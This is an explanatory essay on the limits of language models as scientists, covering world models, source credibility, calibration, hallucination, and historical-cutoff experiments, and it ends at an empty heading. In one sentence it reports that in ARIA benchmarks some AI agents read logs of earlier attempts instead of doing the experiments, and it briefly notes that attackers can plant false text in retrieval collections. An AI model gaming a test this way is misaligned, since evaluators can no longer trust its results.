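# Limits of large language models as scientists: world models, source credibility and knowledge of their own uncertainty

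## How language models are trained and what science asks of them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, then train it further to be useful. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Scientists use LLMs to review literature, analyse data and suggest hypotheses, and increasingly to carry out whole parts of research projects. People disagree about how good LLMs are as scientists. Some critics accept that the models produce fluent text and contain many facts, but argue that they have no robust representation of how the world works, take too little account of where claims come from, and cannot reliably judge their own uncertainty. This section outlines how developers train the models and defines some terms for what scientists do.

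### From text to a working model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. A training algorithm improves performance by adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so nobody writes the rules by hand.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the piece that actually came next becomes more probable. *AI Overview & LLMs*, a set of slides for a general audience by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, illustrates the idea with a simple program that picks each word only from those that follow the previous word somewhere in the Sherlock Holmes stories. One result is "Head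 of deduction that you make of a pretext", which makes no sense as a whole even though every pair of adjacent words appears in the stories.

An LLM predicts the next word from all the text before it, not just the last word. Developers set its weights by training it on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next line of a chemistry paper, so the network picks up a good deal of chemistry during training. But pretraining improves the model's estimate of how likely a piece of text is to appear, not how likely it is to be true, and some sentences are very likely to end in a popular myth.

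Post-training comes next and shapes how the model responds. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on the preferences of human raters, who may like an answer that is wrong, or on an automatic check, which suits mathematics and computer code because a program can confirm the answer. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used.

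A model's learned knowledge is what it took from training and stores in its weights. Its context is the text it is given when it answers: the question, the conversation so far, and any supplied documents. Dietterich (2024), in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, notes that facts stored in weights are hard to update and that answers can't easily be traced to the documents they came from. One remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the context. Editors can then correct the collection without retraining the model, and the answer can cite its source. But Dietterich also notes that learned knowledge can interfere with the retrieved text, and that an attacker can plant false text in the collection.

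An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and taking in their results until a task is done. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), summarises the design as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness, or scaffold, is ordinary code around the model that assembles its instructions, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and starts the next round. For example, if a biologist asks an agent whether a certain gene helps a plant survive drought, the agent might search for papers, load the abstracts into its context, write a program to analyse a public dataset, run it, correct an error and draft a conclusion. Each result becomes part of the context, and the next action depends on it. A false sentence in an abstract from the first search can therefore affect every later step.

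### Predicting what an untried change would do

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found laws that accurately predicted the positions of the planets. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) recounts that Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, which came decades later, applied much more widely. The same formulas cover a cannonball's path, the tides, and the launch of a satellite from the Earth to the Moon. Someone with only Kepler's laws could forecast where Mars would be next spring but would have had no basis for calculating the satellite's path.

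A world model, in the sense that matters here, is an internal account of how some part of the world works that can predict what follows from changes not seen before. *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form, which in words is

p(next state | present state, action, circumstances)

or the probability of each possible next state, given the other three. For a patient, the state might be the course of an infection, the action a dose of a drug, and the circumstances the patient's age and other illnesses.

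Predicting the effect of an action is demanding because records of which events occur together don't show which events cause others. Someone who has studied years of weather records can predict rain quite well from a falling barometer. But if a child pushes the needle down with a finger, using the same pattern to predict the weather would give the wrong answer. Data of this kind usually fit several explanations, so a learner has to favour one of them. Its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others is called its inductive bias.

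*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) defines a research world model as one that predicts, before an experiment is run, how a proposed change will affect the result. The model receives the experimental set-up, the change and the record of earlier attempts. It forecasts the median gain because the same change can produce different gains from one run to the next. The forecast is easy to check by running the experiment. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models in any broader sense, and van Duijn and colleagues' chapter on cognition covers the evidence for and against.

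### Deciding how far to believe a report

Most of what a scientist believes comes from other scientists. An epidemiologist may lack the training to check the statistician's analysis, and the statistician did not collect the blood samples. Philosophers of science have often concluded that research requires trust. Machery (2025) disagrees in *Science Without Trust*, and distinguishes trusting a colleague from relying on one. Trusting someone's report means proceeding as if they have good reasons for it, while relying on them means assuming only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. Baseball managers rely on their players in this sense. Ty Cobb's career batting average of .366 is one of the highest in the sport's history. He still failed more often than he succeeded, but any sensible manager would have played him. Likewise, a lost hiker may follow a stranger's unsure directions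 and ask again at the next chance.

Source credibility is how far one should believe a claim because of who makes it and how they would know. Machery holds that relying on someone is justified when it rests on real signs of their competence and intention. He cites a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later learned that the colleague had made the data up. She had been relying on a communication act, the fact that someone said something, which is separate from whether what they said is true.

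Probability theory turns this into arithmetic. Write the belief in a claim as odds, so that a 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99. When a report of the claim arrives,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the report and the posterior odds those after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the same report if the claim were false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain it with a pregnancy test, for which the ratio is the rate of correct positives divided by the rate of false ones.

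If a surprising claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, and a source is nine times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false, then the source's report raises the odds to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. The probability is low even with such a good source because most claims of this kind are false. Among 1,000 of them, 10 are true and 990 are false. A source that reports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones will report 9 of the true claims and 99 of the false ones, so only 9 of its 108 reports are correct.

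A source that would say the same thing whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its report should not change the probability. A second source as good as the first would raise the probability from 8% to 45% if it were independent, but would leave it at 8% if it had copied the first.

All this assumes that the ratio is known. A test manufacturer can measure it by comparing results with births, but a witness may testify once, about an event that happened once. One strategy is to judge the source by the plausibility of what it reports, and so to revise belief in the claim and belief in the source together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two mathematical versions. In the simpler one, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised, a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss, and the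 listener does not know which. Let h be the prior probability of the claim and r the prior probability that the source is reliable. A true claim then brings a positive report with probability r + (1 − r)/2, and a false claim with probability (1 − r)/2. After a positive report, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

h × r / (h × r + (1 − r)/2)

With r at 80% the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine, the same as in the example above. What the listener should conclude depends heavily on the claim:

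| Belief in the claim before the report | Belief in the claim after it | Belief that the source is reliable (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 88% |

A single wild claim nearly destroys the source's standing, and a claim that fits existing beliefs improves it. This seems sensible, and Hahn and colleagues report experimental evidence that people do something similar. Hahn and colleagues also simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents (simple programs, not language models) that gathered evidence about one claim and shared their opinions. Agents that kept adjusting their trust in this way ended up about as accurate as agents that assumed every source was right 66% of the time. But the adjusting agents could split into camps that were nearly certain of opposite answers, even when they never communicated. The fixed-trust agents never split without communication.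 Anyone who judges sources by agreement with their own beliefs risks dismissing corrections to an early mistake, so independent evidence of a source's competence is useful.

### Saying how sure one is

Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, points out that scientists are used to weather forecasts with probabilities and experimental results with error bars. Such figures are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated person gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are correct.

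The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of answers, p is the confidence in each, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right. Each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the total is 3.30 and the score is 0.33. If they had given the same answers at 60% confidence, each right answer would have contributed 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, and the score would have been 0.24. Even 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than the 0.33 for 90% confidence.

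Self-knowledge requires both calibration and the separate skill of telling good answers from bad ones. Someone who gives ten answers with 60% confidence each and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which four are wrong. The Brier score depends on both skills, so someone who put 100% on the six right answers and 0% on the four wrong ones would get a perfect score of 0.

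Sometimes the right response is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence does not decide the question. Dietterich gives the example of a table of four business executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. If a database containing this table is asked which state Karen Lynch works in, it returns "unknown" because she is not in the table. A statistical model of the same table returns California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%, but the correct answer is Rhode Island. The percentages describe the table accurately but are useless as an answer about Lynch. Dietterich thinks a language model is more like the statistical model than the database.

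### The argument in brief

Critics argue that the way language models are trained may keep them from meeting these requirements. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, which, they say, it can do well on familiar topics without understanding causes well enough to predict the result of an untried experiment. The model learns to continue textbooks, rumours and advertisements alike, and nothing in that task requires it to distinguish what someone said from what is true. It can also generate a confident sentence as easily as a hedged one, so its stated confidence may not match its accuracy. A researcher with all three weaknesses would choose the wrong experiments, believe the wrong papers and fail to notice either mistake.

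Some people argue that language models are limited as scientists because they lack parts that a scientist needs. Others attribute the limits to current training and expect new training to remove them. A third group thinks AI's scientific results already outweigh the limits, whatever their cause.

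## The case that language models lack parts a scientist needs

Critics who think language models lack something a scientist needs disagree about what is missing. Thomas Dietterich would add a store of facts, separate from the skill with language, and a component that oversees the rest of the system. Yann LeCun and Tom Zahavy think a scientist needs a working model of the physical world, and that training on text alone does not supply one. Harry Collins and Simon Thorne think the missing element lies outside the model, in conversations among experts that language models take no part in. If any of these critics is right, training a larger model on more text will not be enough.

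### A store of facts and an overseer

Dietterich describes a language model as a statistical model of a knowledge base, and thinks people want the knowledge base itself. In his example of the table that omits Karen Lynch, the database returns "unknown" because a search for her row finds nothing. The statistical model only counts states, so it gives California a 75% probability for her and would do the same for Charles Darwin.

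Real language models are far more elaborate, but Dietterich thinks they have the same fault. He cites 2023 tests by McCoy and colleagues on tasks such as counting and decoding simple ciphers. Models did much worse when the right answer was unusual text, and tended to give a more probable answer instead. Dietterich calls this "auto-correcting the world". It is a bad habit for a scientist, because the sentence that reports an important result is often an unlikely one. For example, if a chemist measures a melting point 30 degrees away from the handbook's figure, the handbook's figure is still the more probable text.

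Dietterich also doubts the common repairs. Retrieval gives the model documents to draw on, but he cites a 2023 evaluation of AI search engines in which the retrieved documents did not fully support 48.5% of the generated sentences, and 25.5% of the cited documents were irrelevant. Developers can also ask a model to criticise and revise its own answer, or ask it several related questions and keep the most coherent set of replies. He thinks both methods reduce contradictions without fixing their cause. Training on human ratings makes answers less offensive, but he says it "seriously damages" calibration.

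Dietterich would instead build a system from modules. One would handle language, and others would hold common sense, facts about the world and memories of past events. A "situation model" would keep track of the current conversation, including what each party wants and has asserted. Other modules would handle planning and formal reasoning, and an overseer would coordinate the modules and monitor the output. Dietterich draws on evidence from neuroscience suggesting that separate regions of the brain carry out these functions.

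The module for facts would be a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by labelled links. Dietterich takes a sentence about KTNV-TV, a television station in Las Vegas, and represents it as links from the station to "television station" (labelled "instance of"), the E. W. Scripps Company ("owner") and the network ABC ("affiliated with"). If Scripps sold the station, an editor would change one link and every later answer would be up to date. The language network would turn a question into a query, look up the answer in the graph and put it into words. It would also add links as it read. An earlier program, NELL (Never-Ending Learning), ran from 2010 to 2018. It extracted links of this kind, gathered evidence for and against each one, and extended its own set of categories. Dietterich wants researchers to build another NELL that uses language models to read text.

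Dietterich acknowledges that a knowledge graph assumes one coherent, true account of the world, whereas people disagree, cultures differ, and scientific evidence may not settle a question. The system could keep several smaller accounts, each internally consistent, or attach an argument from the evidence to every assertion. Either way, it would have to reason about which sources to trust. Dietterich points out that Google has a whole team rating the trustworthiness of websites, that spammers continually try to defeat it, and that language models are making the team's work harder. He suggests combining evidence from several sources, perhaps with digital signatures to show who wrote what. This would help less if many of the sources were web pages written by the same language model, because those pages would be far from independent.

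Other gaps in the design matter more for science. General rules are hard to write as links between things. Actions, with their preconditions, side effects and costs, are also hard to represent this way, as are continuing processes such as a container filling with water or a battery running down. Experimenters work mostly with these kinds of knowledge. Dietterich also lists the overseer among the open problems, and the monitoring he specifies checks whether an output is socially and ethically acceptable but doesn't estimate whether it is likely to be right. In his design, the system answers "unknown" when a search of the graph fails. This works for a question about who employs Karen Lynch, but not for one about whether a new drug will be safe.

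Since Dietterich's 2024 talk, developers have built rough versions of many of these parts outside the network. The scaffold of a research agent can supply a search engine, a memory, a program that runs calculations and a loop that keeps the model on task. In an early case that Dietterich describes, Valmeekam and colleagues connected GPT-4 to VAL, a program that checks whether a plan is correct, and fed VAL's error reports back into the model's context. GPT-4's performance improved greatly on 50 planning problems it had previously failed. Dietterich's error rates come from GPT-4 and older models, so they are poor evidence about current ones. His structural point is harder to dismiss, because in most agents the language model still oversees its own work, choosing what to search for, which result to believe and when to stop.

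Researchers could test Dietterich's central claim by inventing a few thousand people and their jobs, training a model on articles about them, and then asking it about those people and about others who weren't in the articles. Dietterich should expect a model with no separate store of facts to guess a common employer for the people who weren't included. If the model reliably answered "unknown" for them, even when their names resembled those in the articles, and still answered correctly for the people who were included, it would show that a statistical model can distinguish missing facts from stored ones as a database does, which he thinks it can't.

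### Predicting states of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, starts with actions and processes, which Dietterich leaves as open questions. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that learns, largely by observation, to predict how the world will change, and that tries out possible actions on this internal model before choosing one. The system would predict an abstract summary of the world's next state and ignore details that can't be predicted. For example, a driver approaching a wet bend needs to know whether the car will slide, but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be.

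The argument for such a system is that text leaves out much basic physical knowledge. People rarely write down that a cup pushed off a table will fall, or how a stuck bolt feels just before it gives. A child learns these things by looking and pushing. LeCun's critics can reply that an enormous amount of text does describe actions and their results, including most published experiments, and that a network may have to represent causes to predict such text well. The case for needing LeCun's design would fail if experiments showed that a model trained only on text could predict the results of unfamiliar physical interventions as well as a system that had learned from video and from acting.

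### Induction, deduction and the jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, cites LeCun's paper but makes a narrower claim. He is sure that AI can reason from premises, but doubts that a language model can come up with new ones about the physical world. Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

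Zahavy follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. Suppose a certain oven burns bread on the left side. Predicting from this rule that the next loaf will burn on the left is deduction. Inferring the rule after baking forty loaves there, all burnt on the left, is induction. Finding a single loaf burnt on the left and guessing that it came from that oven is abduction. The guess explains the loaf but may be wrong. He is mostly interested in a harder kind of abduction, in which no known rule explains a surprising observation and somebody has to invent one.

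His case study is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Isaac Newton's account of gravity in 1915. In Newton's physics the acceleration a of a falling object follows from

m_i × a = m_g × g

where m_g is the object's gravitational mass, which sets how hard gravity pulls on it, m_i is its inertial mass, which sets how hard it is to accelerate, and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal they cancel, and everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it. The theory also fitted almost everything else. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury, and astronomers explained it by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was disturbing the orbit.

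Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity. A neural network changes its weights in response to errors, and the errors in Newton's theory were close to zero. A search for a compact account of the data would have given little reason to replace the theory, because adding Vulcan, a hypothetical planet, would have been far simpler than curving space and time. Zahavy also cites experiments on simulated planetary orbits, in which a network predicted well without finding the underlying law.

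Zahavy is much more optimistic about language models' ability to deduce. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913, then rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Finding the mistake took about two years. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly find such an error and, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, derive the theory. It might even identify without help the conflict between the constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time.

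Einstein called the missing step the happiest thought of his life. In his thought experiment, a physicist is in a closed box in deep space, and something pulls the box upwards faster and faster. The physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather. The floor reaches both at the same moment, so from inside they seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would in a vacuum on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing, which is now called the equivalence principle. It means that Newton's unexplained coincidence must hold, and it leads to new predictions, such as that gravity bends light.

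According to Zahavy, Einstein reached the idea by simulating the physical sensations of someone in the box, when no existing words described it. A language model has only words to work with, so Zahavy proposes a world model that an AI can act on. He contrasts Veo, a DeepMind system that generates video, with Genie, which generates environments that respond to a user's actions. Veo can show an apple falling because unsupported things in its training videos usually fall. To repeat the thought experiment, an AI would have to cut the lift's cable and see what happens. Zahavy limits this proposal to the physical sciences, since mathematics has no physical world to simulate.

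The weak point is the role he gives to sensation. The events in the box follow from Newton's laws. Once released, the hammer and the feather keep the speed they had while the floor speeds up, and a student could work that out from a textbook without imagining how anything feels. Einstein had never been in deep space either. The creative part was suspecting that an exact coincidence needed an explanation, and then treating two situations as one. Einstein's remark that words played little part in his thinking is evidence about how he found the principle, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have to find it that way.

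Zahavy also grants that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, already require an abductive leap. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that recent AI systems have improved substantially on these puzzles, although people still do better on some tasks. Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" is therefore too strong for abduction in general, though it might still hold for inventing the situation that needs explaining. There is little direct evidence. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) says that language models' capacity for abduction "remains poorly understood", and introduces a test for it called Elenchos.

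Almost no physicist has achieved anything comparable to general relativity, so a machine that could never have invented it might still be a very good scientist.

### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. He described the test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang (张, 2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by *Nature*.

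Einstein had his "happiest thought", the equivalence principle, in 1907 while finishing a review article on relativity, and it was in print well before 1911. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore read about the leap that Zahavy thinks a language model can't make. It would still have to come up with the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which Einstein reached in 1912, so success would be remarkable. But a test of whether a model could reach the equivalence principle itself would need training data that ends in 1906.

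Several groups have begun training models on old text, and so far the results are poor. An independent researcher, Michael Hla, built one, Machina Mirabilis, from text written before 1900. As Zhang recounts, Hla described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible period prose that showed little grasp of how the phenomena were related.

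These failures are weak evidence about today's leading models, because the historical models are small. Hla's model card *GPT-1905* describes a model with 3.29 billion weights, trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger one, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The supply of old text may limit how much such models can improve. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports an early estimate by talkie's developers that their collection could grow to more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-1905 and talkie are also handicapped by having learned from English text, since Einstein published his work on relativity in German.

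Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training data. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and a modern edition may include a modern introduction. Zhang reports that Levine and colleagues found their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. The questions can also contain later knowledge. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, another of Hla's model cards, describes rewarding a model for reasoning about the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay, presented as observations that 19th-century physics fails to explain. Physicists in 1900 had no such list, and part of the discovery was choosing the few results that mattered from thousands of odd ones, most of which were experimental errors.

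Other tests avoid the shortage of old text. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an AI system by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs, which would at least draw evidence from more than one scientist's work. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. This method can test full-sized models, but their training text still contains the solutions under other names, so a model that answers correctly may only have recognized the solution.

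Invented worlds get around this problem because no book describes their rules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) runs benchmarks in which AI agents experiment on a hidden simulation to discover its rules. However, ARIA found that when old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments. One of the benchmarks counts only the best of each model's three attempts at each world, so its scores reflect a model's best performance rather than its reliability.

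A simulation could also reproduce Einstein's predicament. Its designers could build a world in which a simple but wrong theory fits nearly all the data but can't explain why two quantities are always exactly equal. The agent would get no hint that the equality mattered. Zahavy would be wrong about what language models can't do if models that had learned only from text regularly noticed such equalities, proposed rules that made them necessary, and designed experiments to distinguish the new rules from the old, in worlds that nobody had written about.

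### What experts learn not to read

Scientists also have to decide which ideas deserve their time. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists learn to do this mainly by talking to each other. Thorne is a computer scientist, and Collins is a sociologist who has spent 45 years among the physicists who study gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions.

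The standard gravitational-wave detector is an interferometer, which sends laser light down two long tubes emptied of air and compares the beams when they return. Collins once came across a paper in which a university physics professor argued that interferometers could not pick up the waves in the way everyone supposed. He sent it to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up. One of them praised the text, equations and figures and said that the man knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of them followed it up.

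Collins compiled eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere. Something about the paper's style was wrong. They had never heard of the journal or the author, or come across a similar article by him. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment. The authors and citations in both the journal and the paper came from the same small circle. The paper also looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, which physicists had stopped taking seriously long before.

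The physicists knew that none of this refutes the paper, and one mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". They do consider some strange ideas. When Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than others believed, his colleagues considered the claim because he had earned their respect. Collins and Thorne describe these judgements as tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state as rules. For example, a program could count how often a journal's authors cite each other, but nobody could say in advance how much is too much.

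Tacit knowledge matters in the laboratory too. When the TEA laser was new, many scientists tried to build one from a circuit diagram. The diagram showed a heavy capacitor wired to an electrode, so they naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. People who spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, which was essential because a long wire resists sudden changes in current. Someone could build a working laser this way without knowing why the arrangement worked, and the explanation was published only later.

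New ideas begin in conversation, and most are abandoned there. Those that survive appear in emails, then in preprints and journals, and finally in textbooks. A language model learns from the written stages, so on this argument it may do very well on settled questions. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 chatbots in 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, for example, all correctly answered no. But hardly anything has been written about ideas at the frontier of research, and a model that ignored whatever was rare in print would ignore every new idea as well as crank theories.

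In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins uses a similar division to explain why AI succeeds in some sciences. In a closed problem, people have already agreed on what the objects are and what counts as a result. Chess and mathematical problems are closed, and Collins also includes molecular biology, even the prediction of protein structures that won a Nobel Prize. Computers can beat people at such problems because they are faster and never get tired. In frontier science, researchers are still deciding what to look for and which measurements are data. A program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s, but Collins objects that its data already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to find the pattern in observations full of error.

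This division protects Collins's position from most of AI's successes, since he can classify a solved problem as closed. For the division to be convincing, he has to classify problems before anyone knows whether AI can solve them. The limit to the physical sciences protects Zahavy's position in a similar way. The disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 doesn't fit clearly into either of Collins's categories. Zhang reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called it a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it drew on ideas already in the literature.

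In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 language models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant hoping to win a car chooses one of three boxes, one containing the car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the remaining boxes to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. Collins and Thorne told the models that the players were survivors of an apocalypse, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models recommended switching. Collins and Thorne also asked people, and all ten whose replies they counted raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, because it holds one two times out of three.

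The comparison has three weaknesses. The people had just read an explanation of the original puzzle, so the apocalypse stood out as the change. Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no reasons. Switching is also a defensible answer, because the question doesn't specify that the contestant wants a goat.

Collins and Thorne attribute sudden improvements on puzzles like this to people discussing the answers online, or to developers correcting the models by hand, and they predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two for the same reason. One of their own observations counts against this explanation. An earlier variant gave the boxes glass doors, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT failed it in 2023 and later got it right. Collins then made up a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their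 way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". To test their explanation, researchers could write several variants, publish half of them and keep the rest private. If later models improved only on the published variants, Collins and Thorne would be right. If they improved equally on both, the models would have learned something more general than the answers.

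Much of what the physicists relied on to judge the fringe paper is publicly recorded. An agent with access to a citation database could look up the author's record, the journal's standing and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but they doubt that physicists would accept a statistical measure in place of their own sense of relevance.

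People can also select a model's sources in advance. Google Research's *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* describes a study with Cornell University in which experts scored six AI systems' answers to advanced questions about high-temperature superconductors. The best two, Google's NotebookLM and a custom-built system, both drew on a closed collection of quality-controlled sources. This supports Collins and Thorne on the value of knowing what to leave out. It also suggests that a model without this knowledge can still benefit from it, at least in a field where someone has already sorted the literature.

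AI could also, in principle, have access to experts' conversations. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model with speech could sit in on an expert group, much as Collins did, and learn a good deal. They think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialist one. They also worry about models learning from speech without restriction, because scientists keep their discussions useful by controlling who takes part. Both concerns are about which conversations a model hears and in what order, which developers could control.

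A trial could test whether the written record is enough to learn what not to read. It would use papers so new that nobody has published a response to them. Specialists in a narrow field would each say privately which of a month's papers they would read, which they would ignore and which strange ones deserved a second look. A language model with a search tool, but no access to the specialists' conversations, would sort the same papers. The written record would be enough if the model's choices matched the specialists' choices about as well as those matched each other, including on the strange papers.

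## The case that training causes the limits and new training can remove them

Dietterich, Zahavy and Collins all think a language model lacks something a scientist needs. Other researchers think developers are training the models to do the wrong thing. Pretraining rewards a model for producing likely text, and developers then favour models that score well on tests, so the models learn to guess. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues propose changing how tests treat wrong answers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants a more radical change, which is to train a new kind of model that learns from human text without learning to imitate it.

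### How true text can produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining would produce errors like this even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true birthdays with an equal number of made-up ones and uses a language model to sort them. Any language model can do this after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. The sorter accepts a sentence as true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that

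share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of sentences sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers, and δ is a correction that pretraining tends to make small. A model that often fails to recognise true statements will therefore often write false ones.

If a woman's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model with no information about her gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just short of it. The sorter correctly rejects all the made-up birthdays but also wrongly rejects all the true ones, so it sorts half the sentences wrongly. The formula then puts the share of false statements at 1 − 1/364 or more, which is 99.7%. Someone who picked dates at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time, or 364 times in 365.

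The correction δ compares how often sentences above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text. If they appeared too often in the output, the model could predict the text better by making all of them slightly less likely, so training closes the gap. Kalai and colleagues describe this as a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how often the model writes something, not the confidence its wording expresses. A model that answered a birthday question with each date once in 365 attempts would meet this standard, even if it stated every date as confidently as it states Einstein's birthday.

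To estimate how many facts this affects, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model reads 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. If so many people appear once, many others probably don't appear at all. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next notice from the same source will be about somebody new. The model can only guess that person's birthday, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support this link between facts seen once and errors. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text repeats them often, but much of science consists of details that are rarely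 repeated, such as the dose in one small trial, so a model working as a scientist would run into this problem often.

Models have often invented titles of scientific papers, even though real titles appear repeatedly on CVs and in other papers, so the rarity of facts doesn't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database, which is close to what Dietterich says. But they also describe a weakness that training removed. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because language models read text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

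Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the argument as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible because the proof covers a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and post-training can teach it to depart from them. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because the model would learn how often the writers didn't know something, which doesn't indicate what the model itself doesn't know.

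### Grading that makes guessing pay

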